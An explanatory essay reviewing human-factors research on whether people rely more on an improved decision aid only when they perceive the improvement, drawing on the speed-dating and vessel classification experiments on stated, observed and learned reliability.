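# Does a more reliable tool get used more only if people notice that it is more reliable?

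## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

A decision aid is a tool that proposes answers to its user or takes over part of the user's task. Examples include route planners, spelling checkers, cockpit alarms and software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. A common claim in human factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines, is that people use a more reliable decision aid more only if they notice that it is more reliable. Developers usually try to increase a tool's use by making it more accurate, but if the claim is true, that is not enough unless users notice the improvement.

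Suppose a driver's route planner used to find the fastest way home on seven evenings out of ten, and an update raises that to nine. She stopped using the planner months ago after a bad detour, so the update changes nothing for her. She might have gone back to it if a colleague had told her about the new version, or if she had let it run on the dashboard for a week without following its directions. The claim is harder to judge than this example suggests, because it depends on what exactly she would have to notice and what the word "only" rules out.

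### The terms

Actual reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct, here 70% before the update and 90% after it. Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of that share, and calibration is how closely the two match. In this literature, self-confidence means the user's estimate of their own accuracy without the aid.

Trust is a broader notion than perceived reliability. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or handing the task to it. The review connects these terms through a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. In this scheme, perceived reliability is a belief, trust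 is the attitude it shapes, and reliance is the resulting behaviour. Other factors interfere with this sequence. For example, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

It is useful to distinguish trust from perceived reliability, though some authors treat them as the same thing. A person can believe a tool is 90% reliable and still not want to use it for an important decision.

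### The decision rule

The strictest version of the claim comes from *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. It argues that users need a standard against which to judge an aid's accuracy, and proposes their own performance as that standard. It calls the result of this comparison the aid's perceived utility. On this account, people use the aid when they think it is more accurate than they are. An increase in the aid's actual reliability therefore changes use only when it leads people who thought they were more accurate to think that the aid is.

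Suppose an aid's reliability improves from 70% to 90%. Its user rates their own at 75% and correctly rated the old version at 70%, so they work alone. After some weeks with the better version, their estimate of its reliability rises to 73%. They have noticed an improvement, but they still work alone. If the estimate had risen to 78%, they would have handed the task over. So a rise in perceived reliability can be necessary for more use without being sufficient for it. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where large differences in what a machine can do produce only small differences in trust, as when this 20-point improvement raises the user's estimate by three points.

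Under this rule, a user who rates themselves at 65% was already using the aid before it improved and will keep using it, so the improvement doesn't change their use even if they see it clearly. A user who always rates the aid at 70% will start using it if a bad week lowers their rating of themselves from 75% to 68%.

Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate themselves, in line with a large literature on self-serving judgement, and they found that people also tend to overrate a machine they have not yet worked with. They told participants who were about to search 200 pictures for a hidden soldier that their helper was not perfect, and asked how many errors it would make. Those with an automated helper guessed about 14 on average, or 93% correct, while those who expected help from another person guessed about 46, or 77% correct. If someone expects 93%, an aid that improves from 70%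 to 90% is still less reliable than they expected.

Some experiments had found that people relied more on more reliable machines, and others had not. In one flight simulation, for instance, participants over-relied on a monitoring system whether it was right 87.5% of the time or 56.25% of the time, as long as that figure stayed constant. Dzindolet and colleagues could use the rule to reconcile such results by supposing that higher reliability raised people's estimates past the threshold in some studies but not in others. That is reasonable, but without measurements of what the participants believed, it can fit any result. If use stays the same when reliability rises, perhaps nobody noticed the improvement, or perhaps everybody was already over the threshold. To test the explanation, a researcher has to ask people how accurate they think the aid is and how accurate they think they are themselves.

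### Three readings of "only"

People who defend the claim do not always defend the same thing.

The most modest reading is that users cannot respond to an improvement if they have no evidence of it. Evidence can be almost anything, including outcomes, a published accuracy figure, office gossip, or answers that look more sensible than before. To refute this reading, someone would have to block every source of evidence, improve the tool, and find that use rose because of the improvement. It is hard to imagine how that could happen, so this reading is unlikely to be false but not very informative. It also does not require people to perceive the tool as more reliable, since evidence might affect their behavior without their forming a view of how often the tool is right.

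A stronger reading is that actual reliability has no effect on use once perceived reliability is held constant. The improvement then changes use only by changing the user's estimate of reliability, a pattern that researchers call full mediation and can test for statistically. This reading would be false if two groups gave the same estimate of their aid's accuracy but the group with the 90% aid relied on it more than the group with the 70% aid, all else being equal. Such a result is plausible, because a driver who looks over each proposed route and takes the sensible ones will take more of them after the update, whether or not she has ever thought about the planner's record.

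The broadest reading of "only" is that, when a tool improves, nothing raises its use except people noticing that it is more reliable. A single release in which use rose but people's estimates of its accuracy did not change would refute this reading. That could happen because the new version is faster, an employer requires it, or the workload has grown. Dzindolet and colleagues' decision rule already contradicts this reading, because under that rule a fall in users' self-confidence can also raise use.

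Evidence can count against one of these readings without counting against another. If a high workload leads people to use a tool more, that is evidence against perceived accuracy being the only cause of greater use, but it doesn't bear on the mediation claim. If people use a better aid no more than a worse one, and the study didn't ask about their beliefs, the result doesn't favor any of the three readings.

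### Where the idea came from

In the 1980s Bonnie Muir applied ideas about trust between people to machines. She proposed that operators trust automation that is predictable and dependable and that gives them faith in how it will behave in new situations. She and Neville Moray, and then John Lee and Moray, tested such ideas on simulated pasteurisation plants, where operators could run pumps and other subsystems by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In Lee and Moray's experiments, as Dzindolet and colleagues describe them, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days while one subsystem failed from time to time, and after each session they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

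The decision rule's comparison of trust with self-confidence comes from this work. Operators tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automation when the reverse was true. Lee and See report that a time-series model from Lee and Moray's 1994 paper accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance. Under Muir's theory, operators should have changed their minds after each failure, but they rarely changed how they divided the work within a session.

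The evidence that trust leads to use is weaker than its fame suggests. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between trust and what she calls dependence, meaning use of an aid or agreement with it. She lists two correlations between trust and use from Muir and Moray's 1996 paper, −0.16 and 0.71, each from six people. She lists three from Lee and Moray's 1992 paper, all slightly negative, from eighteen people. Her weighted average over the whole literature is 0.15, so trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, the entry for the 1996 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2021, and records it as a failure.

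Patton's average compares people with one another, so it shows whether trusting people use automation more than wary people do. The claim, however, is about what the same person does when the tool gets better, and a weak correlation across people is compatible with a strong effect within each person. In Patton's own experiments, the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used the automation, which supports the comparison in the rule.

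In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley give a broader list of influences on use, including trust, mental workload and risk. They add that use is difficult to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ greatly.

A year later the claim appeared in nearly its present form. In the introduction to *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998) write that an operator may not use a system fully unless the operator perceives it as reliable. They present this as background, based on Muir and Moray and on Lee and Moray, not as a result of the study. Their own findings are more awkward for the claim. Participants followed several moving targets on a simulated tactical display and could assign any of them to an automatic tracker. Nobody told the eight people in the first experiment how good the tracker would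 be on a given run, and their use of it rose with its reliability. But half of them kept giving the tracker more targets than it could follow, while the other half gave it fewer, and the second group did better than the first without the tracker.

In the second experiment, twenty people worked for two days with a tracker that could follow 89% of the targets and two days with one that could follow 60%. The order varied between people. Two cut their use by half or more when the tracker got worse, one used it 30% more when it got better, and the other seventeen used it about as much as before.

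McFadden and colleagues recorded only actions, response times and errors, so we cannot tell whether the seventeen participants noticed the difference in reliability. They suggest another explanation, which is that even a mediocre tracker was worth having because the task was hard to do by hand and participants could still pick up a target the tracker lost. The rule of comparing two accuracies does not quite apply here, because participants could use the aid without giving up their own attempt.

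Lee and See's 2004 review describes trust as guiding reliance without determining it, since self-confidence, workload and the effort of engaging the machine also affect reliance. The review also describes a feedback loop that matters when a tool improves. People seldom use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and have little reason to trust it more, like the driver who stopped opening her route planner. The strength of this loop depends on the tool. People can see how good an aid is at highlighting possible targets on a screen even if they ignore it, but an operator learns nothing about an automatic pump controller while running the pump by hand. Lee and See suggest the loop as one possible reason why trust did not fully recover when the automation improved in Lee and Moray's plant.

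### Adopting a tool and accepting its answer

The pump controller and the target display also involve different decisions. Users of the controller choose whether to switch it on, while users of the display choose whether to accept each recommendation from a tool that is always present. Patton finds that, in research on aids that are always present, accuracy affects how much people depend on them. When people choose whether to switch the automation on, Patton reports, a small body of work suggests that accuracy matters little and that the combination of trust and self-confidence matters more.

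Dzindolet and colleagues saw something similar in their soldier-spotting task. When participants saw the aid's verdict before answering, they tended to accept it too readily, whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The researchers attributed this to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of doing one's own search. In other experiments, participants saw the verdict only after answering. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count towards a reward in cafeteria coupons. Of those who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. So people may not hand over a task even when told that a tool is better at it than they are.

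At work, the decision to use a tool can be separate from the decision to accept a particular output. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British rail signallers who work with a system that sets train routes automatically. Signallers rarely turn the system off, and usually only in extreme disruption, but they often step in to force or block a particular decision. Their reliance is therefore almost total when measured by whether they keep the system on, but a good deal lower when measured by whether they accept each decision.

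A user who chooses once whether to use a tool, and rates their own reliability at 75%, won't change their choice if the tool's perceived reliability rises from 70% to 73%. A user who decides case by case will be more confident in some answers than in others, so the same rise will make them switch to the tool in every case where their confidence in their own answer is between 70% and 73%.

For single recommendations, researchers often report the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the aid's recommendation. This share can rise with the aid's reliability even when the user doesn't rely on the aid. Imagine a user who answers yes-or-no questions, is right 75% of the time, and never looks at the aid. If their errors and the aid's are unrelated, they will match an aid that is right 70% of the time in 60% of cases (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), and one that is right 90%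 of the time in 70% of cases. The switch fraction avoids this problem because it is the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which the user then changed to its answer.

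## Identical predictions with different accuracy labels: the speed-dating experiments

To separate beliefs about a tool's accuracy from the accuracy itself, researchers can give everyone the same answers but tell different people different things about how accurate those answers are. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three online experiments based on this idea, with a total of 3,793 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

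For each of forty real speed dates, participants read a profile of one of the two people, which included that person's ratings of their partner on qualities such as sincerity and ambition. They guessed whether the person wanted to see the partner again. They then saw a yes-or-no prediction from a machine learning model, a program that had learned to predict such outcomes from data, and could change their guess.

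In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the model made the same forty predictions for everyone. Some participants were told nothing about its accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large speed-dating data set, and they saw this figure again with every prediction. The figures were true because the researchers had built four models that achieved these scores on 500 other daters but made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment.

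After twenty dates, a feedback screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. They then made predictions for the other twenty. They never learned whether any particular prediction was right.

### Two ways to count how often people follow a model

Yin and colleagues measured reliance by the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that matched the model's, and the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer.

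A better aid raises the agreement fraction even for a user who never looks at it, and the same problem arises with a user who sometimes switches. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions without help. Their errors and the aid's are unrelated, and they switch in 40% of disagreements, whichever aid they have. This is what happens when the aid improves from 70% to 90%:

| | Aid right 70% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
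|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the aid's | 58% | 66% |
| First answer differs from the aid's | 42% | 34% |
| User switches (40% of the disagreements) | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Final answer matches the aid's | 74.8% | 79.6% |

Agreement rises by 4.8 points even though the user thinks and behaves exactly as before. This happens because two answerers who are usually right will usually agree, and they agree more often if one of them improves.

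In general, suppose the user is right with probability *p*, the aid is right with probability *q*, and the switch fraction is *s*. The first answers match with probability *a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the final answers match with probability *a* + *s*(1 − *a*). Raising *q* by *d* raises final agreement by (1 − *s*)(2*p* − 1)*d*, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048. The distortion is largest for skilled users who seldom switch, and it disappears for users who are guessing.

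The same 4.8-point increase could come from a real change in reliance. If the aid's accuracy stayed at 70%, the user would have to switch in about 51% of disagreements, up from 40%, to reach 79.6% agreement. A researcher who had only the agreement fractions could not tell the two cases apart.

The switch fraction is a better measure, but it can also rise without any change in what the user thinks of the aid. The 70% aid is right in half of the disagreements, and the 90% aid is right in 79% of them. Suppose the user rechecks each disputed case, and switches in 50% of the cases where the aid is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Their switch fraction is then 40% with the 70% aid and 46% with the 90% aid. It rises because the user is responding to the quality of single answers, like the driver who looks over each proposed route.

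Neither problem affects a comparison between people who saw identical predictions, so both measures are sound in the first experiment.

### What the accuracy figure changed

During the first twenty dates, people who had read a high accuracy figure followed the model more often. The figure accounted for 3.6% of the variance in agreement fractions, 6.1% in switch fractions, and 4.9% in trust, which participants rated on a ten-point scale at the end. A single sentence and its reminders produced these modest effects.

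Almost all the detectable differences in use were between people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% and people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. So a developer who truthfully changed the label from 60% to 70%, or from 90% to 95%, might see little difference in use.

People who were given no accuracy figure behaved like those given a low one. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants had expected an automated helper to be right about 93% of the time before they worked with it. If the speed-dating participants had expected the same, those given no figure should have behaved like those who read 90% or 95%. Perhaps people expect a machine to be less accurate at predicting romance than at finding soldiers in photographs.

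After participants saw the feedback screen, the stated accuracy mattered much less. It accounted for 0.7% of the variance in agreement fractions, 1.4% in switch fractions and 0.8% in trust ratings. No two groups differed detectably in agreement, and the few remaining differences in switching were mostly between participants who had read 60% and those who had read 90% or 95%.

Half the participants earned an extra ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4, on top of a flat $1.50. This did not detectably change how often they followed the model. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, we can't infer much from this about decisions with higher stakes, such as a doctor's or a pilot's.

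The second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether the result depended on the 80% score. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and the feedback screen later showed a score of 55% to some and 100% to others. Before the feedback, people who had read 90% again followed the model more than those who had read 60%. After it, this difference persisted among people who saw a score of 100%, but was no longer detectable among those who saw 55%.

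In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone again received the same predictions for the last twenty dates, so any difference in reliance had to come from what they had read and seen earlier. People who had seen a better score switched to the model's answer more often, whichever accuracy figure they had read. The stated figure also affected reliance at every level of observed accuracy, even 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that this effect did not show up in the second experiment because 60% and 90% are closer together than 50% and 90%.

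People gave a lot of weight to a score from only twenty cases. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, and a model that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time, so both can show 80% accuracy on a feedback screen. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because of a poor start.

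### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, average agreement with the model rose after the feedback in all ten groups, even those whose model had done worse than its label, such as the people who had read 95% and then saw 80%. Switch fractions also rose in all ten groups, but the increase was not statistically significant in three of the four groups that had read 90% or 95%.

Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the participants' own scores. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had done at least as well as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone learned from the feedback screen that the model was better at the task than they were.

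To test this explanation, the researchers looked at the 176 people whose own accuracy was between the stated figure and the observed one. For example, a person might have read that the model was 60% accurate, scored 70% themselves, and then seen the model score 80%. This person should rely on the model less if people compare themselves with the stated figure, but more if they use the observed one. Switch fractions in this group rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The rise was statistically significant for those who had read 60%, but not for the thirty people who had read 70%.

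This is the comparison in Dzindolet and colleagues' decision rule. But the evidence has two weaknesses. Yin and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Every participant also saw the feedback screen, so no group shows how reliance would have changed over forty dates without it. Reliance may have changed because people grew tired of disagreeing with the model's predictions.

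One exception makes tiredness a less likely explanation. In the second experiment, some people read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and had scored below 55% themselves. They did not come to rely on the model more, and their switch fraction fell by about one point, well within the range of chance. The gap between the accuracy they had read and the accuracy they saw may have cancelled the effect of seeing the model outperform them.

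The strict form of the rule also predicts more reliance than people showed. After the feedback, about 97% of participants in the first experiment had seen that the model was more accurate than they were. Someone in that position who had to choose once between their own answers and the model's should have used the model's for the whole task. Yet participants switched to the model's answer in no more than about 60% of disagreements on average. Keeping their own answer could sometimes be reasonable, because they could decide case by case, and a person who is right 60% of the time overall may still have good reason to feel sure about a particular date.

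The feedback screen showed people both the model's score and their own, so we cannot tell how much of the added reliance came from a higher opinion of the model and how much from a lower opinion of themselves. If much of it came from a lower opinion of themselves, people can rely more on a tool even when their opinion of it has stayed the same or fallen.

### What identical predictions can and cannot prove

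In the first experiment, participants were randomly assigned which accuracy figure they read, and everything else on the screen was the same. The difference in reliance before the feedback must therefore have come from the figure. So telling people that the tool is accurate is enough to make them rely on it more, even if its accuracy stays the same.

If people use an improved tool more only when they notice the improvement, then an unnoticed improvement will not increase use. The speed-dating experiments can't test this because the tool never improved. They show that changing what people hear about a tool's accuracy can change how much they rely on it, but they don't show whether anything else can.

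A direct test would give everyone the same accuracy figure, or none, while some people worked with a better model than others. The first half of the third experiment was almost such a test. Before anyone saw the feedback screen, people who had read the same figure were working with models that were right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. But Yin and colleagues analysed only the second half, when everyone's predictions were the same again.

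Speed dating would not be an ideal task for testing whether people respond to an unannounced improvement. They can do so only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and these participants had little ability to do that. In a later experiment on the same task, participants' own guesses were right 53.6% of the time in the first half, barely better than chance. Even if they had not relied more on the better model, we could not conclude that people would do the same with a spelling checker, whose suggestions they can check at a glance.

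The evidence on how the stated accuracy affected participants' beliefs is also incomplete, because Yin and colleagues asked how much participants trusted the model but not how often they thought it was right. Someone who reads "90%" may conclude that the model is good, or that the experimenters want them to follow it.

### Whether a stated figure changes belief

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a later experiment, helps fill this gap. It is the closest thing to a replication, though not an independent one, because Ming Yin worked on both studies. The 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% or 90% and whose observed accuracy was 55% or 95%. After each date, they also said how likely they thought the model's prediction was to be correct.

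Reading 90% instead of 60% raised these estimates only slightly. Among people whose model was right 55% of the time in the first half, the estimates rose by 2.7 percentage points and the switch fraction by 5.5 points. Lee and See's term "poor resolution" fits, since a 30-point difference in the stated figure changed people's estimates by less than three points. This weak effect may also explain why people who had read 95% did not rely on the model less after seeing 80%. If they had never believed the 95%, 80% could have been better than they expected.

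The design may partly explain the small effect on belief. Each prediction came with a confidence score, the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was right. Higher scores raised people's estimates of the model's accuracy but did not reliably make them follow it more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that participants anchored their estimates on the score, which would have reduced the effect of the stated accuracy.

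The feedback screen had a larger effect than the stated figure. Cohen's *d* measures such effects as the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the second half, the stated figure had an effect of 0.27 on belief and 0.19 on switching, while observed accuracy had effects of 0.45 and 0.75. A higher stated figure made people switch more only if the model had also scored well on the screen, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' second experiment.

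Participants in these studies learned the model's observed accuracy by reading a percentage, not by watching the model succeed and fail. They had also read a percentage in the instructions, but this one described the twenty cases they had just done. Psychologists who study choice have found that people decide differently when they read a description of the odds than when they learn the odds from experience. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, point out that most research on automation has varied reliability through experience, although real-world users may well receive a description. They designed a comparison of the two, using warnings about phishing, which is the use of fraudulent messages or websites to trick people into giving away passwords. By their distinction, the speed-dating experiments are almost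 entirely about description, so separate experiments are needed to study how people learn from the outcomes of single cases.

### When the figure changes belief but hardly changes use

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants a description of an automated aid's reliability and then days of experience with it. Participants did two tasks at once with the aid, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants it was 60% reliable, others 75%, and others 90%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

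At first, people expected the aid to be as accurate as the introduction had suggested. Those told it was 90% accurate quickly corrected their estimates, which after the first day no longer differed detectably from the true accuracy of 75%. Those told it was 60% accurate continued to underestimate it until the end, even in the four-day experiment.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers a possible reason for the difference. People often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and so give their errors too much weight. If so, someone who initially believes the tool is 90% accurate will lower their estimate toward its true accuracy, while someone who starts at 60% will have little reason to raise theirs.

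Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in use between the groups, and use generally stayed the same or increased as people gained experience. They conclude that incorrect statements about reliability do not appear to affect use. So perceived reliability differed for days with little sign of a difference in reliance, whereas in the speed-dating task one sentence changed reliance within minutes.

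The second task may explain the contrast. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save attention for other work, and an aid that is right only 60% of the time may still be worth using when there is another task to do. McFadden and colleagues suggested something similar about their mediocre target tracker. Under the decision rule, everyone may already have been over the threshold for using the aid, so believing it was 75% rather than 60% accurate would not have changed their decision. The speed daters' helpers had no other task and could weigh every prediction.

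This result is compatible with the claim that people must notice an improvement before they use a tool more. The aid never improved, and the claim doesn't imply that every change in perception changes use. But the result gives developers reason to doubt that correcting users' beliefs will be enough to change use.

### When people know the figure and still don't follow it

People can also underuse a tool even when they know how accurate it is. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Their own answers were correct 37.0% of the time before they saw the system's answer and 49.8% afterward. If the system was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have done far better by always copying it. The experiment was small, with about 27 people, judging by its statistics.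 Because everyone heard the same accuracy figure, it also can't show what participants would have done without the figure.

People may not really understand what 76% means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy in a loan prediction task. The analogies did not lead people to rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, either in a first study of 281 people or in a second of 248, who each saw analogies from several domains.

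He and colleagues suspect that participants under-relied on the system because they overestimated their own ability to predict loans. An analogy can make the system's accuracy clearer, but it doesn't correct that mistake. In the speed-dating experiments, the feedback screen provided a correction by showing each person's own score next to the model's. Reliance then rose, even among people who had just learned that the model was less accurate than labeled.

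## Reliability that changes without notice: the vessel classification experiments

The speed daters learned how accurate their model was from a percentage on a screen, and never found out whether any single prediction was right. Users of most tools get no up-to-date score, but they see some of the tool's answers turn out right or wrong, and have to work out for themselves whether the tool has changed. Jack Hutchinson, Luke Strickland, Simon Farrell and Shayne Loft set up this situation in an experiment published in 2022 as *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice*. For one group, the aid improved without any announcement, and the researchers measured people's beliefs about its reliability and their use of it on every case.

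### The task and what people came to believe

Undergraduates at the University of Western Australia watched ships on a sea chart. The program highlighted one vessel at a time, and the students used a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, such as cargo vessel. They said how confident they were, and then an automated aid recommended a type, which they accepted or rejected. The next screen showed the correct answer, their own answer and the aid's. On a slider from 0 to 100, they then estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

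In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), each person classified 120 vessels in blocks of eight. For the first 40 vessels, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For the remaining 80, it was right 75% of the time for both groups. Nobody told participants how reliable the aid was or that its reliability changed.

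An improvement in reliability from 60% to 75% ought to matter to users. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below roughly 70% to 75%.

Participants underestimated the aid at first. After the change, both groups' estimates moved slowly toward the aid's actual reliability of 75% but had not quite reached it when the experiment ended. The latest outcome had a large effect on these estimates. Right after the aid made a mistake, participants gave it a lower chance of being right about the next vessel.

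This last habit was unhelpful here. In the second phase the aid was right on six vessels in every block of eight. If it got the first vessel of a block wrong, it would be right on six of the other seven (86%), and if it got the first one right, it would be right on five of the other seven (71%). Participants therefore rated the aid lower when its next answer was more likely to be correct. They had no way of knowing this, and outside the laboratory a recent mistake is often a sign that something has changed.

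### Acceptance that followed the aid more closely than belief did

In the group that began with the 60% aid, acceptance rates followed the aid's true reliability more closely than they followed its perceived reliability. If people used a better tool more only when they noticed that it was better, we would expect the opposite, because acceptance would lag when their estimate of the tool's reliability lagged.

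*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two companion experiments that used the same task with larger and more frequent changes in reliability. In one, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every forty vessels. Some people started at the high level and some at the low one, while a third group had a steady 75% aid. In the other, participants read that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. It was 90% reliable for the first forty vessels, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next forty, and returned to 90% for the last eighty. Experiencing low reliability again caused perceived reliability and acceptance to diverge.

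It is less clear what the divergence means. Participants may have judged each recommendation on its merits. They had rules for classifying vessels, so when the aid disagreed with them, they could check the rules again and see which answer was right. Someone who accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 40% of incorrect ones will accept 70% of the advice from a 60% reliable aid and 77.5% from a 75% reliable aid, even if they have no opinion about how reliable the aid is overall. If participants did judge the advice this way, it would be a real exception to full mediation.

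Another possibility is that nobody's reliance changed. As in the speed-dating task, a better aid matches the user's own first answer more often, and people don't need to rely on an aid to accept advice they already agree with. This increase in agreement can be larger with six possible answers than with two, because a user and an aid that are both wrong will seldom give the same answer when there are six. If a participant is right 70% of the time and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other five types, their first answer matches that of an aid that is right 60% of the time in about 44% of cases, and that of an aid that is right 75% of the time in 54%.

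An overall acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these accounts, and the switch fraction does so only partly, since it also rises when people check disputed advice and more of it is right. The accounts are easiest to tell apart when the participant disagreed with a wrong recommendation. People who have come to think better of the aid should accept such recommendations more often, while people who merely check the advice will be no more willing to accept them than before.

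The third explanation is that the slider did not capture what people believed. It returned to 50 before every judgement, which Strickland and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled answers toward the middle. A person who moves the slider only four-fifths of the way from 50 to their real estimate will report 58% when they believe 60%, and 70% when they believe 75%. They will seem to underestimate the aid and to have missed part of the improvement, even though their beliefs are accurate. People also answered the question, which was about the next vessel, while looking at the latest result. Someone annoyed by a mistake may answer "40%" but still rely on a steadier view of the aid when the next recommendation arrives.

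Some participants may not have used the slider seriously. The 2024 reanalysis excluded 20 of the 260 people in the three experiments because they gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%, or left the slider at 50 more than half the time. In the group that started with the 60% aid, about 30% of the remaining participants whose answers clearly favoured one account of learning over the others gave estimates that looked like random variation around a fixed number. If some of these people learned about the aid but did not bother to report it, the group's average estimate would have moved less than its beliefs did.

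It makes sense that the divergence appeared in the low group. These participants underestimated an aid that then improved, so their estimates had to rise by more than 15 points to become accurate. The high group underestimated an aid that then got worse, so their estimates had to fall by less than 15 points. Slow learning and underestimation therefore add up when an aid improves after a poor start, and this is when acceptance can most exceed the reliability people perceive.

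Comparing the two percentages is also a problem because acceptance and reliability are different quantities. A sensible user need not accept 75% of the advice from an aid that is right 75% of the time. Under the decision rule of Dzindolet and colleagues, a user who could not judge single recommendations should accept all of the aid's advice or none, depending on whether they think the aid is better than they are. Acceptance could therefore be close to true reliability by coincidence.

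The result is still a serious problem for full mediation, since the most natural explanation is that people checked the advice, which they were able to do. It does not count against the weaker idea that users need some evidence of an improvement, because these participants saw every outcome and could examine every recommendation.

### The aid compared with oneself

Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation when they rated the aid's reliability above their own, and the companion experiments found the same pattern. This is the comparison in the decision rule, and the vessel task measured it better than the earlier studies did because participants rated both the aid's reliability and their own on each case before they decided. In the speed-dating experiments, Yin and colleagues had to infer the comparison from the scores that people had seen.

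The confidence rating applied to one vessel at a time, so a higher opinion of the aid should change a participant's behaviour only on vessels where their confidence lies between their old and new estimates of its reliability. People can therefore notice that the aid has improved but accept its advice only slightly more often.

The gap combines a rating of the aid with a rating of the user's self-confidence. A gap of 15 points may open because the user thinks more of the aid or because this vessel is hard to classify. If most of the gap's predictive power came from differences in self-confidence, we would learn little from the result about what happens when an aid improves. The finding is also a correlation. The researchers did not assign people their beliefs at random, so other factors could explain the pattern. For example, a participant who is paying little attention may give low confidence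 ratings and accept whatever the aid recommends.

So perceived reliability seems to influence whether people accept the aid's recommendations, and the aid's actual reliability may have a separate influence through the quality of its individual answers. Both can be true, because a person who is generally wary of the aid can still recognise a good recommendation.

### How an estimate moves after each outcome

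Strickland and colleagues went back to the data from all three experiments to find out how people arrive at their estimates. Their starting point was the delta rule, a standard model of learning from psychology:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the aid was right and 0% if it was wrong. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves toward the latest outcome. For example, if a user thinks the aid is 60% reliable and has a learning rate of 0.03, a right answer from the aid raises the estimate by 0.03 × 40 points, to 61.2%, and a wrong answer lowers it by 0.03 × 60 points, to 58.2%.

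Suppose the aid improves from 60% to 75% and the user's estimate was accurate beforehand. After *n* further uses, the estimate will on average be 75 − 15 × (1 − learning rate)^*n*. The table gives the result for three learning rates close to averages found in the experiments.

| Uses since the improvement | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.03 | Learning rate 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
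| 5 | 60.7% | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 62.7% | 66.8% | 75.0% |
| 40 | 65.0% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| 80 | 68.3% | 73.7% | 75.0% |

At a rate of 0.03, the estimate closes half the gap to the true reliability in about 23 uses and comes within a point of it after about 89. At 0.01, closing half the gap takes 69 uses. At the faster rate, a driver who follows her route planner home every weekday would need more than a month to close half the gap, assuming she finds out each evening whether the route was the quickest, which drivers seldom do.

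A high learning rate looks much better in the table only because the table shows averages, which hide how much a user's estimate varies from case to case. At a rate of 0.38, a single mistake lowers an estimate of 75% to 46.5%. If the aid's mistakes fall at random, the estimate will typically be about 21 points away from 75%, which is more than the whole improvement. At 0.03, the typical distance is about 5 points. So no single learning rate lets a user both react to a change within a few cases and keep a stable view of the aid.

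The participants' estimates dropped sharply after a mistake, but they also followed the aid's long-run reliability over dozens of vessels. When Strickland and colleagues fitted a single learning rate, it was too low to explain the reaction to the latest outcome. When they raised it to match that reaction, the model no longer fitted the slow trend.

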